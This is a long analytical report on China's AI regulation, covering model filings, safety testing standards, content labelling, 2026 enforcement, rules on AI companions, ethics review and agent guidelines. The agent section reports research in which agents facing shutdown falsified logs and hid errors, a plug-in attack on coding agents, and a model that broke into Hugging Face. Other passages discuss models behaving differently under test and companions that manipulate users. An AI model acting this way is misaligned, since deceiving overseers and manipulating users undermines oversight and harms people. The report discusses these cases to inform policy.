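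The CAC did not soften the clause on political content. Both versions require generated content to reflect "core socialist values", the party's official list of national, social and personal virtues, and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. Both also hold the provider responsible for output as if it had produced the content itself. The rules allow for factual errors, such as a wrong date, if the provider has taken reasonable care, but they make no similar allowance for answers that attack the socialist system.

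The Measures are still called "interim" more than three years later. No amendment seems to have appeared, and the CAC was still citing the original text when it announced new filings in November 2026. Changes have instead come through supporting material: test standards, labelling rules and [separate measures for AI companions](#).

### How a chatbot gets permission to launch

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou wants to offer a chatbot that helps pupils with homework. Its first decision settles most of the paperwork. If the chatbot only calls a model that another company has already filed, such as one of Alibaba's, the start-up registers it with the local branch of the CAC. If the start-up has trained its own model, it needs a full filing, which goes roughly like this:

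1. The company checks its training data and tests the model's answers.
2. It writes up the results as a security assessment.
3. It sends the assessment to the provincial branch of the CAC with its user agreement, its rules for the people who label training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
4. Officials put their own questions to the model, and the case goes on to the CAC in Beijing.
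5. If the model passes, the company receives a filing number, which it must show to users together with the model's name.

A generative product also needs an algorithm filing with the central CAC under the older rules (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*). The start-up has to file twice for one chatbot because the CAC added the new system without merging it with the old one.

The law requires a filing only for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The phrase comes from rules for blogs and chat groups, where it meant that users could spread views or organise. An AI homework tutor does not obviously let users do either, but regulators read the phrase broadly. A company opening a chatbot to the public would take a large risk by deciding for itself that the phrase did not apply.

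### The test

The safety duties in the Measures took force 258 days after ChatGPT's release, but for the first six months companies had no final standard to test against. A draft from October 2023 gave them some idea of what to expect. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003, came out on 29 February 2024, 198 days after the Measures took force and 456 days after ChatGPT's release. SESEC describes it as a supporting document that sets a clear standard for the security assessment in Article 17 of the Measures.

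TC260 lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern core socialist values, nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial misconduct such as stealing trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and health. The remaining two risks apply to services that need to be especially reliable, such as medical advice. A company must build its own question banks covering these risks and draw samples from them.

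| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
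| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* reports that TC260's October draft also wanted companies to blacklist any source of training data in which more than 5 percent of the content was illegal or harmful. The final version keeps the 5 percent limit.

TC260 requires testing to include questions that a model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and customs. A model fails if it refuses more than 15 of 300. This prevents a company from passing simply by making its chatbot refuse anything about China. The company has the harder task of making the chatbot give acceptable answers on sensitive subjects.

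The samples are large enough to catch a model that falls far short of the pass mark, but they less reliably separate one just above it from one just below. A chatbot that overall refuses 93 percent of the questions it should refuse, two points too few to pass, would still reach the required 285 refusals on a random sample of 300 about one time in ten. The company also chooses the questions and can run the test again.

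Rare failures are a bigger problem. If a fault produces a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations, a sample of 1,000 questions has less than a one in ten chance of catching it. Even then, one such answer would not fail the model, because the standard tolerates 100 unacceptable answers. With ten million conversations a day, the same fault would produce a thousand dangerous answers daily. A pass mark of 90 percent makes sense for clumsy remarks about a profession or a region, but it seems too low for instructions on making a weapon.

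In November 2025 a national standard, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, replaced TC260-003. The English translation has "basic safety requirements" in its title, while SAMR and SAC, China's two national standards authorities, translate the same word, *anquan*, as "security" in their own English title. The new standard ranks higher than TC260-003, which was a technical document, but it is still only recommended. The Chinese original puts the list of risks and the assessment methods in annexes marked "informative", so the detailed tests are formally guidance within a voluntary standard. A company that wants a filing number still has good reason to follow them.

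CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, found that it gives much more detail than an earlier draft on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has permission. CSET questions how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts when Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models often.

### 1,245 services

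By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 applications that run on another company's filed model, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in its *Announcement on Generative AI Services That Have Completed Filing (September to October 2026)*. At the end of 2025 there were 748 filed services, 446 of them added that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC therefore approved about 50 services a month in the first ten months of 2026, up from about 37 a month in 2025.

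Given this growth, review before launch has evidently not strangled the industry, which was an early worry about the system. Nobody knows, though, how many small companies gave up or never tried. The CAC reports how many services pass but not how many fail.

The latest batch of 133 services included three that run on the phone itself and one that imitates a human companion. The same announcement records a change to only one existing service's filing in two months, though companies update their models far more often. Some updates may be too small to report, but the gap suggests that a filing mostly describes the model as it was on the day it passed.

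### Labels, visible and hidden

Labels are meant to deal with what people make with an AI product after the pre-launch review required by the filing system. By 2025 Chinese regulators had required labels on synthetic media in three sets of rules: the audio and video rule of 2020, the deep synthesis rule and the Interim Measures. None of these set a common technical format, so one company's software could fail to detect another company's label.

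The CAC published draft labelling measures in September 2024, together with a technical standard. Norton Rose Fulbright's *China's proposed AI labelling regulations* explains that the standard is mandatory and supports the measures, and that both are meant to address deepfakes and keep public information credible. Both took effect on 1 September 2025, almost a year after the draft, which was nearly three times as long as the interval for the Interim Measures. Roughly half of that time was notice, which companies needed because generators, platforms and app stores all had to change their software in compatible ways.

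The standard, GB 45438-2025, divides labels into explicit ones, which people can see or hear, and implicit ones, which software reads. A picture carries words saying that AI made it. A video shows them at the start, and an audio clip can use a spoken notice or a short rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. The implicit label is stored in the file's metadata, the descriptive information that accompanies the content. It records that AI made the file, which company's service produced it and what its reference number is.

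Take a user who asks a video generator for a flooded street and posts the result on a social network. The generator adds both labels. The network's software must then look for the hidden one, and what it tells viewers depends on what it finds:

- if the metadata identify the clip as synthetic, the network labels it as AI-generated;
- if they do not, but the user declares that AI made it, the network labels it as possibly AI-generated;
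- if neither is the case, but the software detects a visible label or other traces of AI, the network labels it as suspected.

The network also writes its own name and a reference number into the metadata, so investigators can follow the clip from one platform to the next. App stores must ask developers whether an app offers generative AI, and check its labelling before listing it. The measures forbid anyone to remove, alter or forge a label with malicious intent.

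Using three degrees of certainty is honest, and better than a simple yes or no. The system is weakest at the third level, where everything depends on the network's detector. A screen recording of the flood video loses the metadata, and cropping may remove the visible words, which leaves the clip at this level. If a detector wrongly flags one genuine video in a hundred and a network receives ten million genuine videos a day, 100,000 will be wrongly flagged each day. If engineers make the detector more cautious, it will miss more fakes.

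A user can also legally ask the provider for a copy without the visible label, perhaps for a film or an advertisement, if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the provider keeps a record for at least six months. That seems a fair compromise for honest customers. A fraudster would more likely run an open-weight model on their own computer, with no provider to add a label or keep a record. The labels work best against careless users and companies that would rather not mark their products, both of which are common.

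### Enforcement in 2026

Chinese regulators announced four large actions during the year.

| Announced | Target | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| February | AI content without labels | 13,421 accounts penalised; over 543,000 items removed |
| 28 April | ByteDance's Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng | Operators summoned, warned, penalised and told to fix their labels |
| July | Unfiled models, weak filters, poisoned data, missing labels | Over 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts dealt with; over 6 million items removed |
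| September | False information, impersonation, violent content, harm to minors | Over 2,400 sites and apps and 49,000 accounts dealt with; over 5.61 million items removed |

The February cases were mostly about users. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026) mentions invented stories, impersonations of public figures and fake incidents. Many of these would have been illegal even without a labelling rule. A missing label was easier for regulators to prove, since they did not have to show that anyone believed the story.

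The April case matters more, because ByteDance is one of the country's largest technology companies and the CAC named the products. Jiang (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, describes them as an app for chatting with invented characters, an image and video generator, and a popular video editor known abroad as CapCut. The CAC found that they had breached the Cybersecurity Law and the rules on generative AI and labels. Reuters noted that the CAC penalised those responsible without giving details. The effect of the penalties on ByteDance is unclear, but the case showed other companies that the CAC was inspecting labels less than eight months after the labelling duty began.

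In July the CAC summed up the first stage of a campaign it had begun in April, in a statement carried by Xinhua. The 14,000 products in that summary far outnumber the 2,200 filings and registrations on the register by the end of October, but the two figures don't measure the same thing. The 14,000 include websites and the small custom agents that users build on large platforms, many of which would need no filing of their own. The CAC also did not say how many lacked a filing and how many lacked only a label. Still, many AI products clearly reach the Chinese public without going through the filing or registration process.

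The July statement also shows how much of the work falls on private companies. Huawei added a check of filings and labels to its app store. The AI company Zhipu built a filter for conversations that start innocently until the user reverses the meaning several turns later. MiniMax, another AI company, was blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software. None of these measures needed a new rule. An app store can also stop an unfiled chatbot much faster than a court can.

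By September the campaign had moved on to content. Some of the examples in the CAC's account of this second stage are plainly harmful, such as faked disaster scenes, digital presenters who mislead old people into buying things, and disturbing cartoons made for children. The first example, however, is accounts that used AI to make vulgar versions of *Journey to the West* and *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, which subverted famous characters to attract traffic but deceived nobody. The CAC masked the names of the accounts and apps with asterisks, so outsiders cannot look up the cases and judge for themselves.

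Labels may soon have a stronger legal basis. In July 2026 the CAC published another draft revision of the State Council's general regulation on internet information services, with 94 articles, for a second round of comments. According to Yicai, a new section on "intelligent information services" would require labels on AI content, forbid companies to force AI services on users, and strengthen the response to major AI safety risks. A State Council regulation ranks above departmental rules such as the CAC's and can create penalties that they cannot. But the revision has been slow. The first round of comments was in early 2021, before any of the AI rules existed, and the CAC has since written, issued and enforced four rules of its own.

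### Does the system test safety or obedience?

Critics say that these rules exist mainly to keep chatbots politically reliable. The history of the Interim Measures supports this view, since the CAC relaxed the requirement for truthful content but kept the one for core socialist values. The weighting of the tests supports it too. TC260-003 sets a minimum of 200 blocked keywords for each risk in the group on socialist values and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but no minimum for the other three groups. The questions that a model must refuse come only from the same two groups, so a model could pass the refusal test without being asked about trade secrets or private addresses.

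The list's prohibitions also mostly predate AI, as do the restrictions on training data. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* found that the prohibitions in the draft test mostly match existing rules on what people may publish online. CSET reads "safety" in SAMR and SAC's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, a 2024 draft standard, as including the censorship of criticism of party rule. Kimi K3 gave Human Rights in China evasive answers about Xi and 4 June 1989, as one would expect from a model built to pass the test.

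Political content gets the strictest treatment and the least tolerance for error, but critics go too far if they mean that the tests cover nothing else. Of the 31 risks, 23 fall outside the group on socialist values, and that group itself includes terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, which most countries restrict in some form. The tests also give some protection to, for example, a Chinese woman whom a recruitment chatbot treats unfairly.

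Defenders of the system reply that, to control what chatbots say, the CAC had to build things that any safety regulator would need: a register of models, a duty to test before launch, staff who know how to question a model, and the power to refuse approval. Officials could add 500 prompts about pathogens or explosives to a bank of 500 about subversion, and companies would run them in the same way. Countries without such a system would first have to debate whether the state may inspect a model at all.

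TC260-003 already tells providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that deceives people or copies itself, and to the use of AI to make malware or biological and chemical weapons. MiniMax's filter against viruses is part of the same campaign as the filters against rumours. But TC260 set no question bank, sample size or pass mark for the long-term risks, so they are not among the requirements in the document that a company must meet to get its registration number.

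Changing the questions would also not be enough. The CAC designed its test to judge single answers because a forbidden sentence is visible as soon as the model writes it, but a model that misbehaves over a long task may give good answers along the way. To detect this, testers would have to watch what the model does with real tools over many steps and check whether it behaves differently when there are signs of a test. That takes different skills and much more time than marking 1,000 replies.

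The reply is weakest on the models that worry TC260 most. Under the CAC's July 2023 change, a developer does not have to file a model that it has not offered to the public. This exemption was reasonable for banks and universities when the danger seemed to lie in what a chatbot might say to its users, but it also covers a laboratory's strongest unreleased system. If a Chinese company had been testing the model that broke into Hugging Face, the company would not have had to register the model, assess it or tell the CAC that it existed.

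## AI companions and ethics review

A chatbot can pass the CAC's question tests and still harm a person who talks to it for hours every night. The harm comes from the relationship, so each reply may be lawful. Chinese officials discuss this kind of harm as an ethical problem, but a regulator cannot penalise an "ethical lapse" until a rule describes the conduct. In April 2026 ministries issued two sets of rules that try to define such conduct. The companion measures limit what AI characters may do to the people who use them, and the ethics review measures require committees to examine AI projects before they go ahead.

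"Ethics" is a broad term in Chinese policy writing. In April 2025 a research institute under the industry ministry listed five kinds of ethical risk from AI: violations of people's rights, discrimination, social harm, problems of responsibility and loss of control. Xi, however, names loss of control separately from ethical risks.

### The harms officials cite

An AI companion has a continuing relationship with its user, for example as a friend, a lover or an imitation of a dead relative. China had 70.3 million active users of AI social apps in November 2025, according to an automated digest in Caixin Global's *China Proposes Limits on AI Companion Apps to Curb Addiction* (2025), which credits the data company QuestMobile. In July 2026, *The Beijing News* reported that a CAC official had said human-like AI could endanger minors' health, information security and citizens' lives, and worsen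 "ethical deviation" (*lunli piancha*).

Sun Hongyan, a researcher at the China Youth and Children Research Center, told the overseas edition of *People's Daily* that AI appeals to teenagers because it answers at once, accepts every mood and never refuses. In the same article, a mother said her young son chatted late into the night and lost interest in playing outside. When another parent warned him about standing on the edge of a step, he got angry at the interference. The mother blamed the chatbot for always agreeing with him, though one family's story is not enough to rule out other causes.

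Sun's team surveyed more than 8,500 school pupils in seven provinces and cities in 2025. Over 60 percent had used AI, and nearly half turned to it when something troubled them. More than 20 percent said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026).

These figures cover AI in general, so they may include a pupil who asks a homework app how to deal with a bully. "Nearly half" could mean nearly half of all pupils or nearly half of those who use AI; the latter would be about 30 percent of all pupils. Lonely children may also be the most likely to seek out a chatbot, so the survey cannot show that chatbots make children lonely.

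The evidence of manipulation is more direct. In April and May 2026, reporters from *Southern Metropolis Daily* tested companion apps including EchoMe, Zhumengdao and Miaowu Xiaoshouji. The reporters could skip the youth mode with one tap, characters made sexual innuendos, and some apps charged to unlock intimate scenes. One character, talking about middle school, said it is never too early to start dating.

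For older people, the case rests more on expert opinion and anecdote. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (Yang, 2026) describes a 78-year-old retired teacher who talks to her smart speaker every day and asks an AI assistant whether she can eat sweet potatoes with diabetes. Wang Zhechen, a psychologist at Fudan University, told Xinhua that children and older people become attached more easily because AI is always available and endlessly patient. But Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* cites research in which even brief chatbot conversations eased loneliness, especially among the most isolated older adults, so the people most at risk of dependence may also benefit most.

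Chinese policy circles also followed American lawsuits over suicides, especially the case against Character.ai, whose chatbot had allegedly encouraged a Florida teenager's suicidal thoughts. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, found no comparably publicised case in China when the CAC was drafting its rule.

### What changed between the draft and the final rule

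The CAC published draft measures on "anthropomorphic" (human-like) AI services on 27 December 2025. It issued the final text on 10 April 2026 with the economic planning agency, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator. The measures took effect on 15 July. The table compares the Chinese draft with the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the final measures.

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
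|---|---|---|
| Services covered | AI that imitates human personality and interacts emotionally with people | Only continuing emotional interaction; tutoring, customer service and work tools fall outside unless they offer it |
| Emotional dependence | Providers assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and intervene | Ban on excessive catering that induces dependence; no explicit duty to assess its degree |
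| Long sessions | After two hours, a reminder to pause | Every two hours, a reminder to watch the time |
| Suicide and self-harm | A human takes over the conversation; the provider alerts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider offers help or takes other necessary measures, and alerts the same people |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all conversation data | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
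| Minors | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship | No virtual partners or relatives; guardian's consent for other companions if the user is under 14 |
| Older people | No imitation of the user's relatives | Clear warnings and answers to requests for help; no ban on imitation |
| Size of service | Safety assessment at 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users | The same |
| Fines where no other law applies | None | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; up to 200,000 if someone's life or health suffers |

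Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes the final text as softer overall but stricter on child protection. This is broadly right, although the final text also adds fines that apply to everyone. In 2023, by contrast, the CAC dropped the fine from its generative AI rule. The draft companion rules also included a commitment to prevent "abuse and loss of control" (*lanyong shikong*). The final text omits that phrase and refers to guiding companions towards good uses.

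Article 8 of the final measures comes closest to making an ethical lapse illegal. As published in *Economic Information Daily*, it bars companies from excessively catering to users and inducing emotional dependence or addiction, "damaging users' real interpersonal relationships". It is unclear whether a regulator must prove damage to relationships as well as dependence. If so, the ban would protect a widow with no close relationships less than a husband who neglects his wife for a chatbot. The same article forbids emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. That should be easier to apply, for example to a virtual girlfriend that threatens to leave unless the user buys a gift.

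Dropping the draft's duty to assess dependence has some benefit for privacy, because companies would have had to monitor their users' moods closely. Companies must still warn users who show signs of addiction, but they will identify fewer of these users if they don't measure dependence.

One of the draft's most demanding requirements was that a human take over suicidal conversations, since a large provider would have needed trained staff at all hours. Singer and Sheehan also report a warning from the legal scholar Jeremy Daum that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make matters worse. The final rule avoids this, but it leaves much of the response to the provider's judgement. It also keeps the duty to alert a guardian or emergency contact, which could backfire for a teenager whose distress is about his parents.

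Industry kept most of what it wanted on training data. Almost all Chinese AI companies train their models on users' conversations, so Singer and Sheehan had expected the CAC to weaken the consent requirement. Chinese privacy law treats health information as sensitive, so a provider needs separate consent to train on a user's account of her depression, but probably not on her complaints about her boss. People mix such subjects when they confide in someone, and providers will find it difficult to sort them across millions of conversations.

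The ban on virtual partners is the clearest case where the final text is stricter than the draft. The draft would have allowed a 15-year-old to have a virtual boyfriend with a parent's consent, but the final text bars providers from offering her one. The final text is looser on other companions. It requires a guardian's consent for emotional companionship only for children under 14, while the draft required it for everyone under 18. A 15-year-old can therefore confide in a virtual "friend" without asking her parents, though the app must put her in a minors' mode.

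Older users lost the most protection between the draft and the final rule. The draft would have banned companies from imitating an older user's relatives and required them to notify an emergency contact when such a user's life, health or property was in danger. The final rule keeps a general duty to alert contacts in extreme cases, but it permits the imitation. A widow may find comfort in hearing her late husband's voice, but a fraudster could use a son's voice to ask for money. The drafters removed the ban altogether, though they could have kept it with an exception for consent.

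Even small companies must assess their services at launch and when they add relevant features, and they must do so again when they reach 100,000 monthly users. Provincial CAC offices review the reports each year and can inspect the companies. Just Security points out that emotional dependence is not a separate item in these assessments. Providers report users' ages and how long they use the service, so officials may have to infer dependence from hours of use.

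### After 15 July

The largest companies reacted before the regulators did. Tencent closed the custom characters in its Yuanbao app on 30 June 2026, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced in early July that they would close theirs on the 15th. Doubao alone had about 345 million monthly users in March, though only some of them used characters. Zhang Linghan told *Southern Metropolis Daily* that the platforms had too many user-made characters to check one by one, so they closed the feature to be safe.

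The closures hurt some users. *China News Weekly* interviewed a woman whose boyfriend had died in a car accident in late June. She had cloned his voice and given the character their shared memories. The closing notice arrived four days after she finished it, and she felt she had lost him again. The rule did not forbid her to create the character, since she was an adult. Huang Wenhong, an expert at a state research institute, told *Science and Technology Daily* that the measures set guardrails for companions and did not slow the development of custom characters, although they largely had that effect at Doubao and Qwen.

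Smaller apps kept running, and some gained users from Doubao and Qwen. The overseas edition of *People's Daily* found that EVE and MoMood now required adults to enter their name, identity number and an emergency contact, and that some platforms locked minors out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Maoxiang, the ByteDance companion app that Doubao sent its users to, cut the characters in its minors' mode to four, all teachers or homework helpers. But its privacy policy said only that it "may" verify age, and a child can still register with a parent's identity number.

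Officials have mostly pursued sexual content. After the *Southern Metropolis Daily* investigation, the Hangzhou regulator had EchoMe removed from app stores in May, before the rule took effect. The newspaper found that Miaowu Xiaoshouji was still offering a sexualised 16-year-old character after 15 July. On 20 July the CAC announced a four-month campaign to protect minors online, which targets AI characters that produce suggestive content and includes checks on minors' modes and children's smartwatches, according to *China Education News*.

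The CAC's September account of its AI campaign describes several platforms whose characters had obscene profiles or conversations. The CAC threatens fines or closure for platforms that refuse to correct the problem, but the account does not cite the companion measures. None of these cases involved punishing a company for making its users dependent. Existing law already banned pornography, so the cases provide little evidence of whether the new part of the rule works.

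A practical obstacle is that nobody has said how much dependence is too much. Zhang calls the unclear threshold for intervention the rule's greatest difficulty. TC260 had invited proposals for a supporting standard by February 2026, but in July a senior standards official still described such standards as a next step. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps write standards, has proposed counting a conversation as emotional interaction if it meets two of three tests: the AI detects the user's emotions, it adjusts its answers accordingly, and it writes in a consistently empathetic style. An AI tutor that detects a pupil's frustration and explains more gently would meet the first two. The final measures exclude tutors unless the emotional interaction continues over time, so a standard would also have to define "continuing".

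The rule identifies vulnerable people mainly by age. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) argue in Sun Yat-sen University's journal that mental state should also count. A depressed 30-year-old may need more protection than a cheerful 70-year-old, but the company would have to learn about the depression to provide it.

### Was the companion rule late?

The rule came well after companion products were in mass use. *China News Weekly* dates the boom in Chinese companion products to 2023. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* reports that MiniMax withdrew its companion app Glow from several app stores in April of that year over pornographic content. A product manager said that 80 percent of users had suggestive or explicit conversations with the companions they made. The CAC published a draft rule 32 months after Glow's withdrawal and brought a rule into force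 39 months after it.

Officials moved faster once they had defined the problem. TC260 listed dependence on human-like AI among its risks in September 2025, and the CAC's draft followed about three months later. But the draft then took 200 days to come into force, compared with 126 for the generative AI measures. Singer and Sheehan say the draft acts on the concerns in TC260's framework, which makes this one of the better examples of a framework leading to a binding rule.

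The speed of the technology explains only part of the delay. Dong and Wang quote a 2017 State Council plan that called for assistants capable of emotional interaction, and the 2025 AI Plus policy, which called for faster development of companion apps. The government had therefore been asking for these products for eight years before it drafted rules for them. The 2023 generative AI measures already included a vague instruction to prevent addiction, but regulators neither added details nor enforced it.

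There is a fair defence of waiting. In 2023 the visible problem was pornography, which existing rules covered, and there was little evidence to support a ban on emotional dependence. By late 2025 the CAC could study the American lawsuits and California's new law on companion chatbots, which requires a reminder every three hours for users known to be minors. Other countries were no quicker to adopt national rules. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in September 2025, but nearly a year later it had produced no rule or enforcement action. Still, the wait would be easier to defend if regulators had used it to collect their own evidence on dependence. The survey that state media quote most came only in 2025.

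### Ethics review before release

Ethics review should help with this kind of lag, because a committee examines a project before the public can use the result. China's AI ethics documents were advisory at first. In September 2021 a national expert committee issued ethical norms for AI that set six basic requirements, including fairness, privacy and controllability, and left organisations to apply them.

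The science ministry and nine other bodies went further with their trial measures on science and technology ethics review. The ministry published the measures in October 2023, and they took effect that December. They make universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies responsible for their own reviews. An organisation working in life sciences, medicine or AI must set up a committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas.

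The industry ministry and other departments then consulted on a draft of AI-specific measures from 7 August to 22 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology opened consultation*. Han Kun notes that ten departments issued the final version on 2 April 2026 and that it took effect the same day. It is still a trial measure. Concordia AI found that the departments had deleted a clause that required organisations to have a committee only "where conditions permit". Organisations without a committee can pay an outside service centre to do the review.

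Suppose a company plans a companion for widowed people that imitates the dead spouse. Under the general procedure of 2023, it goes through these steps:

1. The project leader assesses the ethical risks and applies to the committee, which has at least seven members, including experts in ethics or law and people from outside the company.
2. The committee checks the project. For AI, Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) lists human well-being, fairness and justice, and whether the system is controllable and trustworthy. Reviewers also look at how the developers chose their training data.
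3. The committee approves the project, approves it with changes, asks for changes and a second review, or refuses.
4. If it refuses, it must give reasons. The company can appeal in writing, but the appeal goes to the same committee.
5. If the project is on a list of high-risk work, outside experts review it again.

The 2023 list includes three kinds of AI-related work: systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; algorithms that can mobilise public opinion; and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk. The widow's companion could arguably fall under the clause on emotions, though "combine humans and machines" may refer to something closer to a brain implant. Authorities can skip the expert review if another approval procedure already covers ethics. If they treated a chatbot's filing as such a procedure, the company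 would avoid the expert review, which is the only check by people it did not choose.

In 2026 the departments let service centres conduct expert reviews as well as initial ones. Concordia AI reports that a centre is not allowed to do both for the same project, which is a sensible precaution against experts approving their own work. A company's own committee has a similar conflict of interest, since its members may depend on the employer whose product they are judging.

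Ethics review also has less legal force than the companion rule. The five agencies issued the companion measures as a numbered order, which makes them a departmental rule. The science ministry circulated the 2023 review measures by notice, so they depend on other laws for penalties. The 2026 measures appear to have the same weakness, and Xinhua's English report calls them a "guideline".

Acting early raises Collingridge's dilemma again. Before launch, a committee could see that an app sells intimate scenes or that a child can skip its youth mode, but it could hardly know how a million people will feel after talking to a character every day for two years. Review before release therefore works better for detecting manipulation than dependence, which calls for regular checks once people are using the product. The 2023 measures provide for follow-up reviews, generally at least once a year, but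 a companion's model and its users' habits can change much faster.

### Do the committees work?

There is little public evidence that ethics committees have stopped or changed AI products. Zhou Weijia and colleagues (2024), in a Chinese journal of medical ethics, praise the 2023 measures for introducing expert review and a system for certifying committees. Their article discusses how the system should operate but does not measure whether it prevents harm.

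The companion apps are a discouraging case. Their makers had been subject to general ethics review since the end of 2023, and the AI-specific measures had been in force for several weeks when *Southern Metropolis Daily* began its tests. The reporters still found sexual characters and youth modes that anyone could skip, problems a competent reviewer could have seen in an afternoon. The companies may never have held a review, or their committees may have approved the designs.

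On 30 June 2026, the robot maker UBTech launched human-like companion robots priced from 119,800 to 990,000 yuan. Six days later it told the newspaper that it had set up an ethics committee covering everything from research to sales, and that the robots were for adults and offered companionship, not romance. The committee may have helped set those limits, but a company selling robots also has good commercial reasons to announce an ethics committee, whether or not the committee can block a sale.

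Medicine has had ethics review committees for longer than AI has, and they can fail badly. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, official investigators found that the project had used a forged ethics approval. A committee cannot stop a project it doesn't know about, and AI projects may be easier to hide because developers need far less equipment than a fertility clinic.

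The government is still building its ethics review system. In May 2026 the industry ministry began a pilot in provinces that host national AI innovation zones, and Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists emotional dependence among the risks that prompted it. Two state institutes plan standards for risk assessment, review procedures and the skills reviewers need. Publishing how many projects the committees refuse or send back, with the reasons, would help more than another standard, because companies could learn from each other's mistakes and outsiders could see whether the reviews change anything.

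## AI agents and the most capable models

In early 2026, crowds queued outside Tencent's office in Shenzhen for help installing OpenClaw, one of the "lobster" agents that Chen Yixin later warned about. Toh reports in *AI Agent regulation* that the local governments of Shenzhen and Wuxi moved to subsidise projects based on it. Chinese cybersecurity authorities, meanwhile, issued several warnings about OpenClaw, according to Concordia AI.

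An AI agent with access to someone's email, files and bank account can do damage before the user notices, whereas a user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer. Toh asked whether the developer, the platform, the device maker or the user would be legally responsible if an agent made a purchase or mishandled sensitive data. Over the next six months, Chinese authorities gave partial answers in a set of guidelines, a risk framework and a court opinion. These documents mostly concern the sale and use of agents. The warnings about loss of control are mainly about the most capable models, but the companies that train those models have fewer duties.

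### The agent guidelines of May 2026

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued guidelines on agents on 8 May 2026, about two months after the queues at Tencent and apparently without publishing a draft first. Officials had probably begun work before OpenClaw arrived, because the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026) presents the guidelines as a way of carrying out the AI Plus policy of August 2025. That policy aimed for more than 70 percent adoption of agents and new smart devices by 2027. The CAC also gave reporters a safety reason, saying that agents' autonomy and extensive permissions had led to privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and "behavioural loss of control" (*xingwei shikong*).

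Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* provides a full translation of the policy with commentary. Half of the policy's 38 points list places where officials want agents to work, including farms, hospitals, courts and government permit offices. Geopolitechs describes the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way".

The most useful point on human control is the division of decisions into three kinds: those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make by itself. Users keep the right to know about decisions the agent makes by itself, and they have the final say over them.

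A shop owner might let an agent sort her suppliers' invoices by itself, require it to ask her before paying one, and keep decisions about new contracts for herself. The guidelines don't assign particular decisions to these categories, so the developer would have to choose. Her final say is also of little use once the money has left her account. To make her final say effective, developers would have to build agents that stop before any irreversible step, which would make them slower and less convenient.

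The agencies also want better ways to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. If the shop owner's agent started reading her staff's medical records, software would have to notice, pause the agent, cut off its access and restore anything it had changed. The Straits Times reports that the guidelines require developers to improve these abilities. The Chinese text, which the newsletter Sinocism prints beside an English translation, is weaker. In a point about building better tools for the industry, it describes the four abilities as the purpose of safety software that officials would like to see developed. That point does not oblige companies to include them in the agents they sell.

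Chinese research suggests that such tools are promising but unreliable. An incident response system from Tianjin University succeeded over 90 percent of the time in detecting failures, repairing the damage and preventing a repeat, according to Concordia AI's summary of the paper. Another team hid malicious code in plug-ins for coding agents, and the attack worked 95 percent of the time. A third team tested ten leading models in situations where only a harmful act would complete the task. Eight misbehaved in more than 65 percent of cases, and agents that expected to be shut down falsified logs and hid their errors.

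The researchers designed these situations to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates in ordinary use are probably much lower. The falsified logs still matter because the guidelines call for ways to verify and trace what agents have done, and investigators can't rely on a log that the agent can edit. The agencies suggest exploring blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. This would protect existing entries, but it would not stop an agent from writing false ones.

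The guidelines have little legal force. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them "guidelines", but their Chinese title is "implementation opinions", a type of document that cannot create penalties. They also have no start date. In sensitive sectors, the CAC and the responsible ministries are to decide where companies may use agents, and to apply filing, testing and product recalls under existing laws and standards. For office work and entertainment, companies will mostly assess themselves.

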